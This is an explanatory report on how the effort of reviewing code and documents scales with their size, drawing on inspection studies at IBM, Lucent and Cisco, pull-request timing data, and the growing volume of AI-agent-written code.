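# How the effort of reviewing code and documents grows with their size

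## What does it mean for review effort to grow with size?

Review is the reading of a piece of work, normally by someone other than its author, to find what is wrong with it and decide whether to accept it. Programmers review each other's code, lawyers review contracts, and engineers review specifications before anyone builds from them. Software engineers have measured review since the 1970s and have repeatedly found that people who review large pieces of work report fewer defects per line or page than people who review small ones. Many take this as proof that review effort grows disproportionately with size. The question has become more pressing because AI tools increase the volume of code that needs review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tools are turning review into a growing bottleneck. But disproportionate effort can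 mean several things, which a small example can distinguish.

### Reviewing 200 lines

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes its program to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. The change adds or alters 200 lines in five files. The programmer submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, and a colleague reviews it.

The colleague starts with the purpose. The description explains that an order can have only one code and that codes expire at midnight. Without it, a reviewer could not tell whether something in the code was a mistake or intended. Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 reviews from their own work queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer began by building this kind of context, and in the other two the reviewer already had it.

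The reviewer next reads the change, which review tools show as a diff, a file-by-file display of the lines added and removed. The observed reviewers mostly read small changes straight through, the largest being 176 lines. With larger changes, they tended to work in chunks, clear the easy files before the hard ones, or start from the core and work outwards. Chunking added reading for two reviewers, who went back at the end and read the whole change again to make sure that the pieces fitted together. At 200 lines, the discount change is around the size where reading straight through stops being the obvious choice.

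The reviewer also needs to understand some code outside the 200 lines. The checkout now produces a lower total, but the shop's unchanged refund code still pays back the full price. To notice this, the reviewer has to follow the total from the changed code to every place that uses it. *CG-Diff* (2026), a paper on a tool that arranges changes by which function calls which, summarises earlier findings that reviewers understand the reason for a change fairly easily but have more trouble seeing how it relates to the rest of the code. Familiarity with the code helps a good deal. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of the order in which reviewers comment on files, recounts a Microsoft survey in which developers reported taking longer over files they did not know.

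The reviewer then writes a comment beside each problem and gives a verdict. In the study by Gonçalves and colleagues, participants asked for changes in 11 reviews, left comments without a verdict in nine, and approved five. When the author sends back a corrected version, the reviewer checks the fixes, usually without rereading everything. One of the ten participants said that by the third round he ignored files that had received no comments.

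### From inspection meetings to pull requests

The habit of measuring all this goes back to IBM, where Fagan (1976) described a formal procedure called inspection in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. The four participants are a moderator (ideally from an unrelated project), the designer, the coder and a tester. After an overview of the material, each participant prepares alone. At the meeting, one person paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic, while the others look for errors. The group does not discuss solutions. The author then reworks the material, and the moderator checks that every error has been fixed. If the rework touches more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspects all of it again. For the discount change, that means rework of more than ten lines.

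Fagan also published rates as starting figures for scheduling. For systems code, a participant prepares at 125 lines an hour, the meeting covers 150 lines an hour, and rework takes 16 hours per thousand lines. If all four people prepare, the discount change takes about 12 person-hours of preparation and meeting and another three of rework. Rates were much faster at the insurer Aetna, where participants reviewing a COBOL business application prepared at 709 lines an hour and meetings covered 539. At those rates, the 12 person-hours would fall to under three.

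A review rate in lines per hour assumes that effort grows in proportion to size, so twice the lines take twice the hours. Fagan did observe that teams found fewer errors after about two hours, so he limited sessions to two hours and allowed two a day. At 150 lines an hour, a session covers 300 lines, and a thousand lines take four sessions over two days. Person-hours still grow in proportion to size, but the review is spread over more days. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) therefore distinguish effort, the person-hours spent, from interval, the calendar time taken. One release of an AT&T telephone switch, with about half a million new and changed lines, could require some 1,500 inspections of roughly 330 lines each. They estimated that inspections lengthened one such release from 60 weeks to 70.

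Such scheduling trouble, along with evidence that the meeting contributed little, helped push it out of ordinary practice. Fagan thought reviewers found few errors while preparing and most of them in the meeting, but later studies cited by Porter and colleagues found the reverse. In today's pull request reviews, one or two colleagues read the change when they have time, comment in a web tool, and approve it or send it back, generally within hours to a day according to Kamalı and colleagues. Automated tests usually run first. The comments have changed too. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing inspection to AI agents, cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments were style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent.

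### Counting what a review finds

Suppose the discount change, the *artifact* under review, contains ten defects. The reviewer finds six in one hour, and the author fixes all six correctly.

| Term | Meaning | Discount change |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines of code, or pages | 200 lines |
| Defect | Anything in the artifact that must be corrected | 10 present |
| Yield | Share of the defects present that the review finds | 60 percent |
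| Defect density found | Defects found per thousand lines, or per page | 30 per thousand lines |
| Residual defects | Defects still in the artifact after review | 4 |
| Review rate | Lines or pages one reviewer reads per hour | 200 lines per hour |

Most of these terms can be defined in more than one way. Fagan left comments out of his line counts; if 40 of the 200 lines are comments, leaving them out raises the density for the same six defects from 30 to 37.5 per thousand lines. He also counted as errors only conditions that would make the program malfunction or miss its specified results. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, counted any departure from quality requirements, including requirements that the code be easy to test and maintain. A reviewer can look twice as productive under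 one definition as under another.

Yield is harder still to measure, because nobody knows at the time of the review how many defects there are. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and calculated it afterwards. In the Aetna program, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand lines, later testing found 8, and none appeared in six months of use, so he put the efficiency at 38 out of 46, or 82 percent. Any error that stayed hidden would lower the figure. A team can also use its past yield to estimate how many errors remain after an inspection. If its inspections normally catch half the errors and one finds ten, about ten remain.

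The density of errors found is popular because it needs no such guesswork, but it leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. Fagan ranked modules by it to pick out the error-prone ones. One module with four errors in 128 lines had 31 per thousand lines, and another with three in 195 had 15. He added that the ranking holds only if the inspections were about equally efficient. Otherwise, a module that people skimmed can look less error-prone than it is.

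### Three cost curves

Suppose the discount change grows to 2,000 lines with the same defect density, so that it contains 100 defects. There are three reasonable ways to ask how much longer the review takes, and each has its own answer.

One meaning of review effort is the *time actually spent*. Reviewers do not simply spend time in proportion to the size of the change. Asked how they cope with very large changes, one participant in a study by Gonçalves and colleagues replied, "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI", meaning the automated tests. Suppose the colleague spends three hours on the large change.

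Another is the *time needed for a constant yield*, here 60 percent. The third is the *time needed for a constant number of residual defects*, here four, which requires a yield of 96 percent on the larger change.

In a simple model, all defects are equally hard to spot, and an hour spent on any 200 lines catches 60 percent of the defects remaining there. The share missed after *t* hours on *N* lines is then e^(−*kt*/*N*), with *k* about 183 lines per hour. If 2,000 lines contain 100 defects, three hours of review catch 24 and leave 76. Catching 60 percent takes ten hours and leaves 40. Leaving only four takes (*N*/*k*) × ln(100/4), or about 35 hours.

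So the same reviewer, with the same skill, could spend three, ten or 35 hours reviewing the same artifact. In the three-hour review, the density of defects found drops from 30 per thousand lines to 12. In this model, the density drops only because the reviewer gives each line less attention. Someone who saw the steep fall in a plot of density against size might wrongly conclude that defects are harder to find in larger changes.

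The model underestimates the effort of reviewing large artifacts. Reviewers find the easy defects first, so they usually find fewer in a second hour on the same lines, and a 2,000-line change may need more tracing per line than a 200-line one. If so, the ten-hour estimate would rise, and the 35-hour estimate would rise further. Regardless, if defects are equally dense at every size, keeping the number of missed defects fixed requires finding a larger share of all defects as size grows, so effort must grow faster than it would at a constant yield.

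Which of the three matters depends on who is asking. A manager planning the week needs to know how much time people will actually spend. A team comparing two review methods wants to hold the yield equal. The shop's owner has reason to care about residual defects, because a bug that lets customers order for free does the same damage whether it came from a small change or a large one.

### The scaling exponent

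The formula effort = *a* × size^*b* describes any of these curves. The constant *a* sets the general level, and the scaling exponent *b* sets the shape. Growth is linear when *b* is 1, sublinear when *b* is below 1, and superlinear when *b* is above 1.

| Exponent *b* | Growth | Cost of a tenfold larger artifact | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sublinear | 3.2 times | Falls to about a third |
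| 1 | Linear | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | Superlinear | 20 times | Doubles |
| 2 | Superlinear (quadratic) | 100 times | Rises tenfold |

Small differences in *b* matter more as size grows. When *b* is 1.3, a hundredfold increase in size multiplies effort by about 400, four times as much as linear growth would. In the example, the time actually spent grows with an exponent of about 0.5, the time needed for a constant yield with an exponent of 1, and the time needed to leave four defects with an exponent of about 1.5.

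An exponent describes only the range of sizes over which it was measured. In the same model, the exponent for four residual defects is lower, about 1.2, from 2,000 to 20,000 lines, because the logarithm in the formula flattens out. Among small changes, time that doesn't depend on size also lowers the exponent. If ten minutes of the hour spent on the 200-line discount change went into learning its purpose, and a 20-line change needs the same ten minutes, the smaller change takes 15 minutes in all. It takes a quarter of the time for a tenth of the size, which gives an exponent of 0.6 even though reading time grows linearly. A study of mostly tiny changes can therefore find sublinear growth that may not hold for large ones.

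### Work that succeeds half the time

The large artifacts now come increasingly from AI agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools, without a person directing each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes their ability by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people do the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length *t*. They then ran every agent on every task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

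probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. This is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. The horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter.

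The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the people METR timed lacked the background that a regular project member would have. In 2025 the longest horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured was about 110 minutes. METR extended the tests to longer tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the leading models' horizon has reached about a working week and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

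METR can score most attempts automatically, but someone who gives an agent a week's work usually cannot, and has to review the result to learn whether the agent succeeded. If the effort of an adequate review grows linearly with the size of the artifact, it stays a fixed fraction of the effort of doing the work by hand. If it grows superlinearly, that fraction rises until, at some size, reviewing the work takes more effort than doing it by hand.

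## How much more time do reviewers spend on larger artifacts?

Most studies of review time have measured how long a change took to get through review, which includes nights, weekends and the reviewer's other work. The best evidence on the hours reviewers worked comes from formal reviews in the 1990s, where effort rose with size, but much more slowly.

### 340 reviews at Lucent

*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analyses 340 reviews from the telecoms manufacturer Lucent's optical networking centre in Nuremberg, which spent 12 to 18 percent of its development effort on reviews. As in Fagan's inspections, reviewers prepared alone and then met, but the moderator had no rule on how many people to invite. One member of each team entered the artifact's size, the hours spent and the number of defects in a database, and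 the researchers removed faulty entries before the analysis.

The researchers tested a simple causal model in which a larger artifact contains more defects and makes reviewers prepare for longer, and longer preparation finds more defects. Effort means the total preparation hours of all reviewers. The researchers expected each effect to weaken as the numbers grew, so for effort they used the scaling formula with an exponent between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line, ln(effort) = ln(*a*) + *b* × ln(size), which ordinary regression can fit. They treated defects in the same way.

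| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 145 | 94 | 101 |
| Median size | 24 pages | 22.5 pages | 1,450 lines |
| Median total effort, including meetings | 7 person-hours | 6 person-hours | 8 person-hours |
| Coefficient, size to preparation effort | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.287 |
| Coefficient, preparation effort to defects found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Coefficient, size to defects found directly | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 (not significant) |

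Preparation had a much larger effect than size on the number of defects found in specifications and code. In code reviews, the total effect of size was 0.29, of which 0.13 was direct and the rest came through extra preparation (0.287 × 0.56), while the effect of preparation was 0.56. Size came close to preparation only for designs, at 0.52 against 0.53. The direction of these effects is an assumption. Finding more defects may also lengthen preparation, because reviewers have to write them down.

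The 0.287 for code looks like a scaling exponent, but it isn't one. These are standardized coefficients: when the logarithm of size rises by one standard deviation, the logarithm of effort rises by 0.287 of its own standard deviation. To get the exponent *b*, one has to rescale:

*b* = coefficient × (standard deviation of ln effort ÷ standard deviation of ln size)

For the exponent *b* to reach 1 in code reviews, effort would have to be about 3.5 times as spread out as size on the logarithmic scale. The published figures suggest that effort was less spread out than size. The upper quartile of total effort for code was 13 person-hours, 1.6 times the median, while the upper quartile of size appears to be 3,420 lines, 2.4 times the median. These figures would put *b* near 0.2, so a component ten times larger got perhaps 60 percent more effort. This estimate is rough because it uses total effort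 in place of preparation effort, but only a very large error would bring *b* anywhere near 1.

Size was also a poor guide to how long any particular review took. It explained about 3 percent of the variation in effort for specifications, 24 percent for designs and 8 percent for code, calculated by squaring each coefficient, since size was the only predictor in the equation. Part of the reason may be that the centre reviewed heavily modified artifacts as well as new ones, and the researchers suspected that the two behave differently. If reviewers of a modified component read mainly the changed parts, its recorded size would overstate what they read, and the true link between reading and effort would be stronger than the coefficients suggest.

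The researchers also reported that effort rises with size up to a point and then reaches a plateau, although a power curve with an exponent below 1 keeps rising, only more and more slowly. To explain the plateau, they considered a cap on the number of reviewers and reviewer fatigue. They rejected the cap because of what they knew about how the centre worked, and settled on fatigue. But nobody measured tiredness, and the researchers had also named deadlines as a reason why people stop preparing.

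### How fast the Lucent reviewers read

The medians allow an estimate of reading speed. Most reviews had three reviewers. If each read all of a 1,450-line component and the team spent eight person-hours in total, each person spent about 2.7 hours, or one hour per 540 lines. That rate counts the meeting as reading time. In most reviews, preparation took at least as long as the meeting. If it took exactly half of the total, each reviewer prepared for 80 minutes and read almost 1,100 lines an hour.

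Reviewers reading alone therefore probably covered between 540 and 1,100 lines an hour. That is four to nine times Fagan's rate of 125 for systems code, but the range includes the 709 that reviewers managed on Aetna's COBOL. At Fagan's rate, three people would have needed about 35 person-hours to prepare for the median component. The estimated speeds are rough, because the median size and the median effort may come from different reviews, and a team could have divided a component among its members. But reviewers reading at anything like these speeds were not studying every line closely.

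### Timestamps from open source and company projects

Pull requests leave precise timestamps, so there is far more data on modern reviews than on older ones, but hardly any of it measures hours worked. Many developers believe that large changes take disproportionately long to review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a claim from the contributor guide of Chromium, Google's open source browser project, that review time "often increases exponentially with patch size".

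*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) found that elapsed review time grew much more slowly than the size of the change. The study covered six projects, including Apache and Linux, whose developers reviewed changes by email, and measured the interval from the author's message to the last comment. Where review came before the change entered the code base, the median interval was between 23 and 46 hours, depending on the project. A regression modelled the logarithm of the interval using the logarithm of lines changed, the number of reviewers, people's experience, the project and the type of review. The unstandardized coefficient on lines changed was 0.13, so the interval grew in proportion to lines changed raised to the power 0.13, with the other variables held constant. In this model, doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines lengthened the interval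 by 9 percent, or 1.8 hours, while one more reviewer added 28 hours.

By the same exponent, a change ten times larger would take only 35 percent longer. However, the median change in these projects had between 11 and 32 lines, so the exponent is weak evidence about changes of several thousand lines. The model also holds the number of reviewers constant, so if larger changes attract more reviewers, the interval grows faster with size than an exponent of 0.13 implies. The full model explained only 29 percent of the variation.

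Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. The median size was 22 lines, and the median time to merge was about 18 hours. The rank correlation between size and time to merge was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the larger change always takes longer. It ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python and barely differed between days of the week. In another 401,790 reviews on two other platforms, the correlation between size and time to approval ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

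The correlation between size and time to merge is weak but positive in every group the researchers looked at, so their conclusion that the two are unrelated is too strong. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how steeply time rises with size. Review time could rise sharply with size while time to merge correlates only weakly with it, if the time that changes spend in queues varies enough. The researchers allowed for something like this when they suggested that review may be a minor part of the time to merge.

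At Google, the median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones, according to *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of the logs of nine million reviewed changes, as quoted in Graphite's *how google does code review*. Part of the five-hour wait is reading time, and part is probably the reviewer putting off a long job.

### Why waiting time is a poor stand-in for working time

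Suppose the colleague reviewing the discount change takes one hour for 200 lines and ten hours for 2,000, so the work grows in proportion to size. If each change also waits 17 hours for attention, the elapsed time rises from 18 hours to 27, which means it grows with size at an exponent of about 0.18. Someone who saw only the timestamps would think size hardly mattered, although the reviewer's work grew tenfold. Elapsed time can also greatly overstate the work of reviewing a change, as when the colleague puts off a daunting one until after the weekend.

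Elapsed review time depends heavily on weekends. Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022) tried to predict how long changes at Meta would spend in review, and found that the day of the week was the strongest predictor (*Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*). Once they excluded weekend hours, neither the size of the change nor the number of meetings in the reviewers' calendars had much predictive power. Review times also differ widely between projects. In *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026), medium-sized changes took a median of at least 180 hours in one group of open source projects and about 25 hours in another.

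In a blog post, Meta (2022) distinguished "Time In Review", how long a change waits on its reviewers, from "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) randomly added a named reviewer to some changes that authors had sent to a whole team. Those changes spent 11.6 percent less time in review because they waited less, with no significant drop in the time people spent looking at them.

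### Studies that time the reviewer

Few researchers have studied review time of any kind. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites a survey of the field in which only four of 139 papers were about it. However, Rigby and colleagues note that SmartBear's review software has logged viewing time since 2006, partly to catch people who approve a change too quickly for its size. A much-cited study from 2006 covers about 2,500 reviews at Cisco.

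Meta still logs viewing time, but its published experiments compare ways of choosing reviewers, not changes of different sizes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial on the riskiest 5 percent of changes. Assigning an extra reviewer and warning authors before they merged produced more comments and revisions but increased reviewing time by only 0.45 percent.

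*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking, a more precise method, to study practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. They spent longer on the labelled code but scanned it in much the same way, with eye movements of about the same length. The paper concludes that the extra time did not make the review more thorough, though eye movements are limited evidence for that. The study does show that reviewing time can change when the code and its size stay the same.

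Weekly totals suggest that reviewers are working for only a small part of the time a review takes. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours of reviewing a week at Google and a self-reported 6.4 hours among open source developers. In a survey of 100 people for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median was about three hours. The median Google developer reviews four changes a week, so a typical change gets roughly 50 minutes of work, while the whole review process takes a median of just under four hours.

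*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, lines per change landed by a person rose by 106 percent and changes per developer rose by 51 percent, mostly because of AI agents. Reviewing all of that code at the old pace per line would take each developer about three times as many hours. Instead, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

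### Time spent and time needed

The evidence on working time is thin and mostly old, but it consistently suggests that review time grows more slowly than artifact size. At Lucent, reviewers spent more total hours on larger artifacts but fewer hours per line, with total hours growing as size raised to a power well below 1. Timestamps from more than a million later changes are consistent with this, although they mostly reflect time spent waiting in queues.

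These figures have two possible explanations. Larger artifacts may need less attention per line, because some of the work, such as learning the artifact's purpose, takes about the same time at any size. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's study of its own AI review assistant, attributes the higher review time per line of small pull requests to this kind of fixed work. Or larger artifacts may need just as much attention per line, or more, and reviewers may stop before they finish, like the colleague who spent three hours on the 2,000-line discount change.

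The Lucent data tend to support the explanation that reviewers stop early. Among artifacts of similar size, the reviews with more preparation found more defects, so teams that prepared less probably missed some that they would have found with more time. The code reviews found an average of seven defects per thousand lines, but nobody counted the defects they missed, so we don't know how many more they would have found.

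## Does the share of defects found fall as the artifact grows?

The share of defects found probably falls when reviewers spend little more time on a large artifact than on a small one, but hardly anyone has measured this directly. Most of the evidence is about the number of defects found per line or page, which can fall even when reviewers catch the same share of defects at every size. The best-known figures come from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006.

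### 2,500 reviews at Cisco

For ten months, 50 developers working on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, reviewed every change before it entered the code base. They completed about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, using a tool called Code Collaborator. SmartBear, which sold the tool, analysed the data and published the results in a book and in a summary on the website CM Crossroads. The reviews were informal, and SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that they involved no meetings or printouts.

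The tool recorded the lines reviewed, the hours spent and the defects that reviewers logged. Conley reports in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that SmartBear's analysts did not fully trust the logged defects, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which would include a renamed variable as well as a bug.

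The 300 reviews averaged 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61 percent of them found no defects. In the rest, the density was spread evenly between 10 and 130, which would put their average near 70 and the average of all 300 near 27. That is close to the published 32, which suggests that the analysts averaged the densities of individual reviews, so that a 20-line review counted as much as a 2,000-line one.

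Defect density was often several times the average in reviews of fewer than 200 lines and fell steeply above that size. Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes it as "almost zero after 400". Smart Bear recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the absolute maximum. Cisco's developers averaged 1,280 lines per review (3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews), though a few enormous changes may account for much of that.

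SmartBear's explanation was that nobody wants to spend weeks on a review, so people do a worse job on each file when there are more files. It also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the review, except in some small reviews, where the rate was higher.

### Fifteen defects in an hour

Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and always stops after an hour. The table shows how the density of defects found changes as the artifact grows, and how the yield changes under two assumptions about how many defects there were to find.

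| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Density found, per thousand lines | Yield if the code has 100 defects per thousand lines | Yield if every artifact has 20 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 75 | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 400 | 15 | 37.5 | 37.5 percent | 75 percent |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 15 percent | 75 percent |

The density of defects found falls from 75 to 15 in both cases. The yield falls just as steeply if defects are equally common in all the code, but it doesn't change if the 1,000-line artifact contains only 20 defects. The second assumption is extreme, but nobody at Cisco knew how many defects the code contained, so the density figures alone cannot rule it out.

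SmartBear's white paper defines defect density as the number of defects found in a given amount of code, "not how many there are", but its summary of the study treats density as a measure of how effective a review is. The argument is that when two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects is more effective, and that dividing by the number of lines extends the comparison to reviews of different code. The first step is sound because both reviewers had the same defects to find, but the second works only if all the code contains about the same number of defects per thousand lines.

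The company did consider this problem when it interpreted another result. In about 15 percent of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and those reviews found very few defects. SmartBear thought the authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have lulled the reviewers. After reading a sample, it settled on the first explanation. For large changes, which might also contain fewer defects per line, SmartBear considered only the reviewers' behaviour.

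The constant hourly rate is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The density found equals defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so if neither depends on the size of the review, density can't either. Conley reports that the analysts saw no clear relation between reading speed and size. At least one of these findings must be less exact than it sounds, probably the constant rate. The evidence for it was that 94 percent of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, which is only an upper limit and includes every review that found nothing. Reviewers of large changes may well have found fewer defects per hour than reviewers of small ones.

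The 200-line boundary is doubtful too. A reviewer who always finds 15 defects, whatever the size, produces a density of 150 per thousand lines at 100 lines, 75 at 200, 37.5 at 400 and about 19 at 800. The density halves each time the size doubles, with no threshold at any size. On an ordinary graph, the curve still seems to have a bend because it drops steeply and then flattens, but where the bend appears depends on how the axes are drawn.

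### Dividing by size

Researchers who studied the size of program modules had already run into this problem. Several plotted defects per line against module size and concluded that small modules had the most defects per line, or that there was an ideal size. One proposed ideal was 25 to 80 executable lines, and another was 877. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* that both results came from dividing defects by module size.

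They illustrated the point with lung cancer. Among smokers, the death rate rises with the number of packs smoked per day. But dividing the death rate by the number of packs makes the lightest smokers look worst off and about three-quarters of a pack a day look safest.

The same thing happens with purely random data. El Emam and colleagues cite a formula by Chayes for the correlation between a ratio and its own denominator, when the two original quantities are unrelated. Applied to defects and size, it is approximately:

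correlation of (defects ÷ size) with size ≈ −*v*ₛ ÷ √(*v*ₛ² + *v*_d²)

Here *v*ₛ and *v*_d are the standard deviations of size and defects, each divided by its mean. The correlation is about −0.71 if *v*ₛ and *v*_d are equal and about −0.89 if *v*ₛ is twice *v*_d. So one should expect a strong negative correlation between density and size when the number of defects found is unrelated to size.

A falling density curve still shows that the number of defects found grows more slowly than size, because density would stay level if the two grew in proportion. For Cisco, one would expect this if reviewers spent about an hour on a change whatever its size.

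El Emam and colleagues also looked for a size threshold without dividing by size. They studied 326 classes, the self-contained units of object-oriented programs, from two telecommunications systems and a word processor. They modelled the chance that users would run into a fault in a class, first with a smooth effect of size and then with a threshold. The threshold model was no better for any of the three systems. The result is about faults in classes, not reviews, but it doesn't support the idea that something about code changes sharply at a particular size.

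### Fewer defects per line in larger modules

Larger modules do seem to contain fewer defects per line, even when the analysis doesn't divide defects by size. Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of relative defect proneness*, followed the classes in ten programs from KOffice, an open source office suite, between 1998 and 2006. For each change to a class, they recorded the class's size and whether the change fixed a defect, judging by words such as "bug" and "fix" in the developer's description. They estimated how the chance of a fix grew with size.

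The chance that a class needed a fix grew as its size raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.84, depending on the program. The exponent was below 1 with 95 percent confidence in nine of the ten programs and with 85 percent confidence in the tenth. At the median exponent, 0.59, a class ten times as long is about four times as likely to need a fix, so its risk per line is about 40 percent of the smaller class's.

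They applied this to two sets of classes that each total 10,000 lines. The first has 80 classes of 100 lines and two of 1,000, and the second has 20 of 100 lines and eight of 1,000. With the exponent they found for KOffice's painting program, the first set carries 2.09 times the risk of the second. A reviewer who caught the same share of the defects in both sets would report about twice the defect density in the first. Someone who plotted those densities against class size might well conclude that the reviewer had been careless with the large classes.

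The exponents may be too low, because Koru and colleagues could count only defects that someone had found and fixed. If defects are easier to notice in small modules, as some earlier researchers suggested, large modules hold more undiscovered ones. Module size also differs from change size, since a 1,000-line change may touch dozens of small classes.

Even so, the exponents give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the earlier example, a 200-line artifact contained 20 defects and the reviewer found 15. With exponents from 0.41 to 0.84, a 1,000-line artifact would contain between 39 and 78 defects, compared with 100 if defects were equally dense. A reviewer who still found only 15 would have a yield of between 19 and 39 percent, down from 75 percent. If the number found stays the same, the yield falls whenever a larger artifact contains more defects, even if they are less dense.

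Yield therefore probably fell with size in the Cisco data, because large changes very likely contained more defects than small ones. The data can't be used to determine how much of the fall came from reviewers spending too little time per line and how much, if any, came from large changes being harder to review.

### 88 inspections of a compiler

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) had much tighter control over the inspections they studied at Lucent. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* covers 88 inspections of a compiler for the company's telephone switches. The researchers assigned reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers and varied team size and the number of sessions. One of the researchers joined the project and attended 125 of the 130 meetings. They counted an issue as a defect only if fixing it changed how the program ran, a much narrower definition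 than SmartBear's.

The correlation between the size of the inspected code and the number of defects found was 0.40, so size alone accounted for about 16 percent of the variation. The researchers then fitted a model that also included the part of the compiler the code belonged to, which reviewers took part and how the inspection was organised. The model divided the variation in defects found as follows.

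| Factor | Share of variation in defects found |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 16 percent |
| Part of the compiler | 12 percent |
| Presence of two particular reviewers | 18 percent |
| Team size, number of sessions, repair between sessions | 2 percent |
| Unexplained | 52 percent |

Whether two particular people were on the team mattered slightly more than how much code the team had to read. Organising the inspections differently had almost no effect. The effect of which part of the compiler was inspected is harder to interpret, because different authors wrote different parts, some earlier than others. Inspections in the first three months, about a third of the total, found noticeably more defects than later ones.

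The logarithm of size fitted the data better than size itself or its square root. This doesn't show that the number of defects found levels off in larger inspections, or even that density fell. The researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which usually predicts the logarithm of the expected count. With the logarithm of size as the predictor, the model becomes the scaling formula, defects found = *a* × size^*b*. The logarithm would therefore be the right choice even if *b* were exactly 1, in which case defects found would grow in proportion to size and density would stay constant.

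Preparation time correlated only weakly (0.26) with the number of defects each reviewer found. Porter and colleagues left it out of the model because a long preparation can be both a cause and a result of finding many defects, as in the Lucent reviews from Nuremberg.

In this experiment, as in the Cisco study, the researchers knew how many defects each inspection found but not how many there were, so they could not tell whether the share found fell with size. The experiment's tighter controls do make it better evidence than the Cisco study about reviewers and team structure.

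### Comments and missed bugs in modern review

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft, the share of review comments that code authors found useful fell as the number of files in a change grew, though the decline was noticeable only at 20 files or more. It also reports that only about 15 percent of comments point to a possible defect. The share of useful comments doesn't measure how many problems the reviewers missed.

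The total number of useful comments is more informative. Czerwonka's *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering* presents research by Bosu, Greiler and Bird on reviews at Microsoft. The total rises until a change has 25 to 30 files, stays steady until 55 to 65 files, and then starts to fall.

Dividing by size cannot explain this, because these are totals. The total is steady between 30 and 60 files, so useful comments per file roughly halve. Beyond 65 files, authors get fewer useful comments in total despite submitting more work. Some very large changes are mechanical, such as renaming something everywhere it appears, and give reviewers little to comment on. Apart from that caveat, the falling total is the best sign in modern data that reviewers catch a smaller share of the problems in very large changes.

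Reviewers also comment less on files that come later in a change. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) discusses *First Come First Served*, a paper that covers 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, and puts the drop at about 16 percent per file. At that rate, the tenth file would get about a fifth as many comments as the first. The whole change would get at most about six times as many comments as the first file, however many files it had.

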